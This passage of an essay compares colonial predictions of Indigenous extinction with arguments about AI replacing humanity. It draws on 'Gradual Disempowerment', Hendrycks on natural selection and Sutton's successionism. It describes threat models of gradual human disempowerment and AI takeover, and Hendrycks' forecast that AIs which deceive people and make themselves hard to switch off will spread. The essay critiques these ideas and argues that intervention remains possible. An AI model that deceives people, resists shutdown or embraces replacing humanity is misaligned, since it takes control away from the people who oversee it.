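A larger group of writers calls AI colonial without discussing succession. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022) describes scholars who think the AI industry repeats an old pattern, in which powerful countries enriched themselves by taking other people's land, resources and labour. The article warns that equating the AI industry with colonialism would belittle what colonised peoples suffered. An essay from the Stanford Humanities Center discusses whether AI is a new coloniser of Indigenous peoples, and gives the political data firm Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of personal data as an example of modern colonialism.

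King (2026), in *AI is Anti-Indigenous, Emerging as the New Colonial Force*, makes a similar charge on behalf of the Sogorea Te' Land Trust, an Indigenous organisation in California. Kiki King denies that AI is intelligent, learns or is conscious, and regards such words as marketing. On this view, AI could not be humanity's successor, the colonisers are the companies that sell it, and Indigenous peoples are once again among those harmed.

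Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University, criticizes people who fear AI. His paper *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) connects talk of AI ending the world with earlier warnings that white people were about to lose their dominance. One of his examples is Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color* (1920), published while other authors were still predicting that Aboriginal Australians would die out. Ali suggests that the "world" whose end people fear is the order that European conquest created after 1492, and that such fears help to maintain white power, though he allows that this may be "merely rhetorical".

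Ali supports this partly by pointing out that the people who predict an AI apocalypse are mostly white, male and Western. That is relevant to whose fears get attention, but it cannot show why these people are afraid or whether they are wrong. He is also writing about Europeans' fears for themselves, whereas the dying-race claim was a forecast Europeans made about other people.

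## Testing the comparison with AI replacement

Each of the four claims that made up the dying-race claim has a counterpart in arguments about AI succession. The pairs in the table are inferences from the texts, and some of the writers would probably object to the comparison.

| Claim | About Indigenous peoples | About humanity and AI | What could test the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Their numbers are falling | People are losing influence over economies, governments and culture | Measures of how much work, spending and decision-making people still do |
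| Extinction | They will fall until nobody is left | People will lose all control, and may die out | Dated forecasts, though waiting for the date could be fatal |
| Necessity | A law of God or nature makes this unavoidable | Competition or superior intelligence makes this unavoidable | Whether companies and governments can agree on limits and keep to them |
| Progress | The replacement improves humanity | The replacement improves the universe | No measurement, since the answer depends on what one values |

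### Decline and extinction

Colonized populations really did decline, even where the counts were poor, whereas in the AI debate researchers worry that people will lose influence rather than numbers. Jan Kulveit, who also wrote about successionism, describes this worry with Douglas and other colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that markets and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without people. Firms have to pay workers, who then have money to spend on what they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they cannot ignore them entirely. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. The same could happen in any state if AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue.

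When "Gradual Disempowerment" was published in January 2025, labour's share of American national output had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. A long fall in that share would be evidence for the paper's version of the decline claim, though other things can also lower wages. The paper also recommends tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much popular culture people still produce.

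A head count is too simple a measure here. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and says people can have it to different degrees and at different levels. A shopkeeper who lets an AI order her stock has given up control of the ordering, but may have more control over whether the shop makes money. The buyer she used to employ has lost control of both. The paper adds that disruption alone can make people lose control, without any AI gaining it. Humanity would then decline without a successor, which is a problem for the view that AI would inherit what humanity loses.

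Fenton projected the Māori population by extending a series of falling figures. Forecasts of human extinction from AI have no such series to extend, so they rely on an account of how it would happen. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people stay comfortable but matter less and less, and a harsh one, in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they cannot afford necessities. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ended in extinction. Critch thought the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050.

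Critch's forecast is as specific as Walter Buller's prediction in 1884 that only a remnant of the Māori would survive in twenty-five years, but Critch gave even odds, whereas Buller was sure. Census-takers could correct Buller by counting people, but if somebody wrongly assures the world that AI is safe, nobody may be left to correct the mistake.

### Laws and choices

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) states the most explicit law in the AI debate. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their features to later versions, and differ in how well they spread. He argues that AI systems meet all three conditions because companies build many kinds, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells. He expects the AIs that spread most to include ones that gain power, deceive people when that helps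 them, and make themselves hard to switch off, since those traits help a system last. He writes that selection is "assured given basic conditions" and that only its strength is in question.

Wallace reasoned similarly in 1864, but then treated a forecast about particular peoples as if it were as certain as the general principle. Hendrycks mostly avoids this mistake. He says that the pressure depends on how fast AIs adapt, how varied they are, and how hard companies and countries compete, all of which people can influence. He calls for safety research, regulation like that of aviation, and international agreements, and concludes that it is possible to "escape and thwart Darwinian logic".

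*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Fenton's table had the same kind of weakness, because he assumed that the conditions of fourteen years would last for a century. The objection shows that the AI scenarios are conditional on continued progress. It does not show that progress will stop, and so far it has not stopped.

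The comparison with colonial writing holds best where people describe choices as natural laws. Hendrycks imagines military leaders who expect a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but certain defeat without them. They deploy the weapons, and each can say that the war left no alternative, much as Governor Burnett said of the settlers' war in California, although an arms treaty might have provided one. But Burnett commanded the militia and could have held it back by himself, whereas a single AI company that stops may lose its business to a rival, so several parties have to agree. Reaching agreement is hard, but the difficulty is political, and countries have reached imperfect agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons before.

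Predictions can also discourage the actions that would prove them wrong. Kulveit and colleagues call one version "anticipatory disinvestment". If firms expect AI to take over a task, they stop training people to do it, and young people stop learning it. A few years later there are too few skilled people, and the firms need the AI. Congress did something similar with the Dawes Act, which made it harder for the Indian population to grow by leaving no land for a larger one. The AI version is an argument rather than a measured effect. The same could happen in politics, because legislators who believe that nobody can stop succession will not pass the laws that would test that belief.

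Whether a frightening forecast has this effect depends on what the forecaster asks for. Prichard predicted the extermination of whole peoples and recommended that scholars document them, while William Cooper feared the extinction of his own people and asked the King to prevent it. Kulveit and his co-authors are closer to Cooper, because they propose legal limits on what AI systems may own and decide, taxes on AI revenue, and faster and more representative democratic institutions. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but insist that it is "currently possible to intervene". One of them, David Duvenaud, made the argument in The Guardian and suggested four steps that people could take. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* summarises his message by saying that the outcome "isn't inevitable".

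Counting these authors as successionists because they think AI could win would be the same mistake as counting Cooper among those who believed in a doomed race.

### From "will" to "should"

Hendrycks finds the views of Larry Page, Richard Sutton and the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber "deeply alarming". Schmidhuber wrote that humans will not remain "the crown of creation", but that this is okay because they are part of a grander scheme leading the universe towards greater complexity. Hendrycks thinks many such thinkers confuse evolution with progress, and assume that people should welcome whatever evolution tends towards.

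One of his counterexamples is the human appetite for sugar and fat, which evolved but harms people where food is plentiful. Another is the evolutionary arms race, in which one species grows claws and another a shell, and often neither ends up better off than its ancestors. AIs that competed in this way could be locked in permanent conflict, so unrestrained selection would also be bad for the AIs that are supposed to replace humanity.

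He then accepts, for the sake of argument, the successionists' aim of filling the universe with advanced minds. He estimates that delay would lose at most a few galaxies a year, whereas haste could lose everything. Even someone who accepts the progress claim therefore has a reason to go slowly.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit separates two claims that successionists tend to swap: that some form of succession might eventually happen and be good, and that the forms likely to happen by default are good. Te Rangi Hiroa expected Māori and Europeans to merge by intermarriage. He could approve of that distant result without approving of every way of reaching it, and he thought the colonial wars were unnecessary.

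### Jackson's generations and Sutton's offspring

Jackson, in his *Annual Message to Congress (1830)*, compared the disappearance of Indian nations to "the extinction of one generation to make room for another". Sutton told Patel that people could regard AIs as "our offspring" and be proud of them. Jackson was carrying out an expulsion, while Sutton was speculating about the future. But both described replacement as succession within a family, which hides who decides on it and who consents to it.

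Jackson spoke for the people who would take over, and those who had to make room for them were not their parents. Sutton at least belongs to the generation that would make room, but he would be giving up everyone else's place as well as his own. Parents also decide for themselves whether to have a child, whereas a small number of companies and laboratories are deciding whether to build these AI offspring, and most of the people who would have to live with them have no say.

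Sutton called succession inevitable, which left his audience to choose only how to feel about it. Jackson also asked for a change of feeling, saying that true philanthropy "reconciles the mind" to such losses. An audience that does what either man asked is no longer discussing whether the replacement should happen.

Jackson and Sutton also each chose a viewpoint from which the losses look small. Jackson took "a comprehensive view of the general interests of the human race", and asked what good man would prefer forests and "a few thousand savages" to a republic of 12 million "happy people". About two million of those people were enslaved. Sutton proposed to take "the point of view of the universe", from which designed intelligence is a stage comparable to the formation of the first stars. The human race, which included the Choctaws, does have interests, but the universe has none that anyone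 knows of, so anyone who claims to speak for it can decide what its interests are.

A year after Jackson reported that the Choctaws had agreed to go, George W. Harkins, a young Choctaw chief, contradicted him as the Choctaws were leaving Mississippi. In *George W. Harkins to the American People*, he wrote that Americans called the departure "our own voluntary acts", but that "such is not the case". He compared the Choctaws to a stranger misled by false guides until he is surrounded by fire and water, who takes to the water because the fire is certain to kill him. In a passage on the University of Houston's Digital History site, he said that the Choctaws had been "hedged in by two evils" and had chosen the lesser, and that they would not live under laws "where our voice could not be heard in their formation".

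Sutton wants any change to be "voluntary rather than imposed". By the standard in Harkins's letter, people have not volunteered if somebody else has removed their other options, even if they make a choice and sign an agreement. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI spreading through choices of roughly this kind. A firm hands decisions to AI because its rivals have done so, and a person uses AI tools because avoiding them means losing touch with friends and coworkers. Everyone could agree to each of these steps without anyone having agreed to the result.

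Sutton observed that most people already have no influence over atom bombs or governments, and suggested that they work on their own goals and families instead. Harkins treated the same lack of influence as an injury. Sutton also warned against the "feeling of entitlement" that comes from having been here first. Harkins said his ancestors had owned their freedom as a birthright, and that Americans had made the Choctaws buy it. Someone can think that the people now living on a planet should have a say in whether something replaces them without believing that a species owns its planet forever.

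Patel took the comparison of AI to our children more seriously than Sutton did. He said that parents should not plan their children's careers, but that they do try to give them good values before the children have any power. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give. Patel didn't think so, but replied that this had never stopped people from teaching their children to be honest. On his reading, the comparison is a reason to take care before creating AI.

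Sutton also suggested that humans might give rise to AI as the Neanderthals gave rise to *Homo sapiens*. But the Neanderthals were a separate branch of the human family. They died out about 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had spread into their territory, and left only a little of their DNA in people alive today. Their history is a better example of displacement than of descent. Victorian evolutionists made a similar mistake when they treated separate branches of the human family tree as successive stages of a single line.

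### Where the comparison fails

The racial theorists' central belief, that races formed an inborn hierarchy, was false, and the peoples they considered incapable of civilisation were editing newspapers and practising medicine. AI, however, may surpass humans. Patel mentioned that AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it has gone well beyond that since. Hendrycks points out that computer chips work at least a million times faster than neurons, and that an AI can copy itself exactly, whereas a person takes about twenty years to raise and educate. He quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. A critic who only says that successionists sound like Barnard has not answered these arguments.

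Settlers had real advantages, such as guns and numbers, which helped them take land but gave them no right to it. This distinction between advantage and right matters more with AI, because the claim that AI is superior could turn out to be true.

The motives also differ. A settler could leave the farm he took to his children, but someone who builds an AI that displaces humanity displaces his own children too. Hendrycks argues that the AIs would win an AI race, not the American or Chinese government or any company. Owning the AIs might not help for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge on the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. For now, the builders gain money and prestige, and AI companies have an obvious reason to resist rules that would cut their profits. Self-interest could therefore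 explain their haste, but it less easily explains why anyone would welcome human extinction.

A false forecast in the nineteenth century also does not refute a forecast now. The Māori population recovered for reasons unrelated to AI. Some peoples, such as the Yahi, did disappear as communities, and others survived partly because people ignored the prediction and vaccinated them, fed them or prevented the sale of their land. The history discredits the practice of extending a short trend and calling it a law without looking for anything that might change it. Arguing that humanity will be fine because earlier predictions of extinction failed would extend a trend in the same way.

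### What successionists can reply

Successionists can turn the comparison against their critics. When Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist", he was accusing a defender of humanity of ranking beings by birth. Kulveit notes that others call this "substrate-chauvinism", meaning prejudice against minds made of silicon. The charge has some merit, since someone who tortured a conscious machine merely because it was a machine would be behaving much like a racist. But deciding not to build a successor wrongs no existing being, and people can refuse to be displaced without denying anyone else's worth. The Cherokees who refused to leave Georgia, for example, were not showing prejudice against Georgians. Successionists also rank groups themselves when they propose, as Barnard did, that one group should give place to a higher one.

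A stronger reply is that AIs may deserve moral standing. Kulveit calls successionism "false and dangerous", yet he also thinks it is unsound to flatly deny that AIs have moral standing. If AIs can suffer, people who keep them as tools might be the ones in the colonists' position. That would be a reason to treat AIs well, and perhaps to give them a voice in decisions, but it would not entitle them to take humanity's place. Settlers had full moral standing and still had no right to Choctaw land. The case is harder if conscious AIs multiply so fast that they outnumber people, because if each counted equally, they could take over by majority vote. Nobody has a settled answer to this problem, and that is a good reason to decide how many conscious AIs to make before making them.

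Successionists can also object to being psychologised. Kulveit explained their belief largely by the comfort it gives, and one reader replied that it was bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write much the same post about people who worry about AI safety. The objection is fair, and it applies to the history too. Settlers found the dying-race claim convenient, but it took a census to show that it was wrong. The convenience of a belief is only a reason to ask for better evidence, and the same is true when people enjoy feeling that they alone have noticed a catastrophe.

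Kulveit listed some counter-arguments in an appendix, including that people alive today have no right to decide on extinction for everyone who might come after them. Whether that argument is right doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

### Using this history as an illustration

One can also object to making the comparison at all, because it uses Indigenous suffering to illustrate somebody else's worry. It treats humanity as the victim, including the descendants of people who took the land. It can also accidentally repeat the dying-race claim, since "We could go the way of the Indians" works as a warning only if the listener thinks the Indians are gone.

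*Gradual Disempowerment* does not make that mistake. Kulveit and colleagues use Indigenous cultures in North America today as an example of what might happen to human culture. They consider these cultures in some ways more vibrant than ever, though marginal within modern states. But they do not explain how the cultures became marginal. They leave out the seized land and broken treaties, so they end up using a conquest as an example of gradual change that nobody directs.

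The comparison is easier to defend when it names the people responsible and treats Indigenous writers as participants in the argument. Western Carolina University's *Extract from the President's Message* shows that the Cherokee Phoenix printed Jackson's message in December 1830, including his remark about "a few savage hunters", so its Cherokee readers could judge the description for themselves. The Choctaw Nation publishes Harkins's letter on its website, with notes by its staff. The Nation records that Harkins was elected a district chief in 1850 and helped to re-establish it in the West.

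Harkins is worth quoting because he reasoned well about consent. Quoting him for that reason is different from using the Choctaws to illustrate humanity's fate, but it does not fully answer the objection. People whose ancestors made that journey may reasonably not want it used to make a point about AI.
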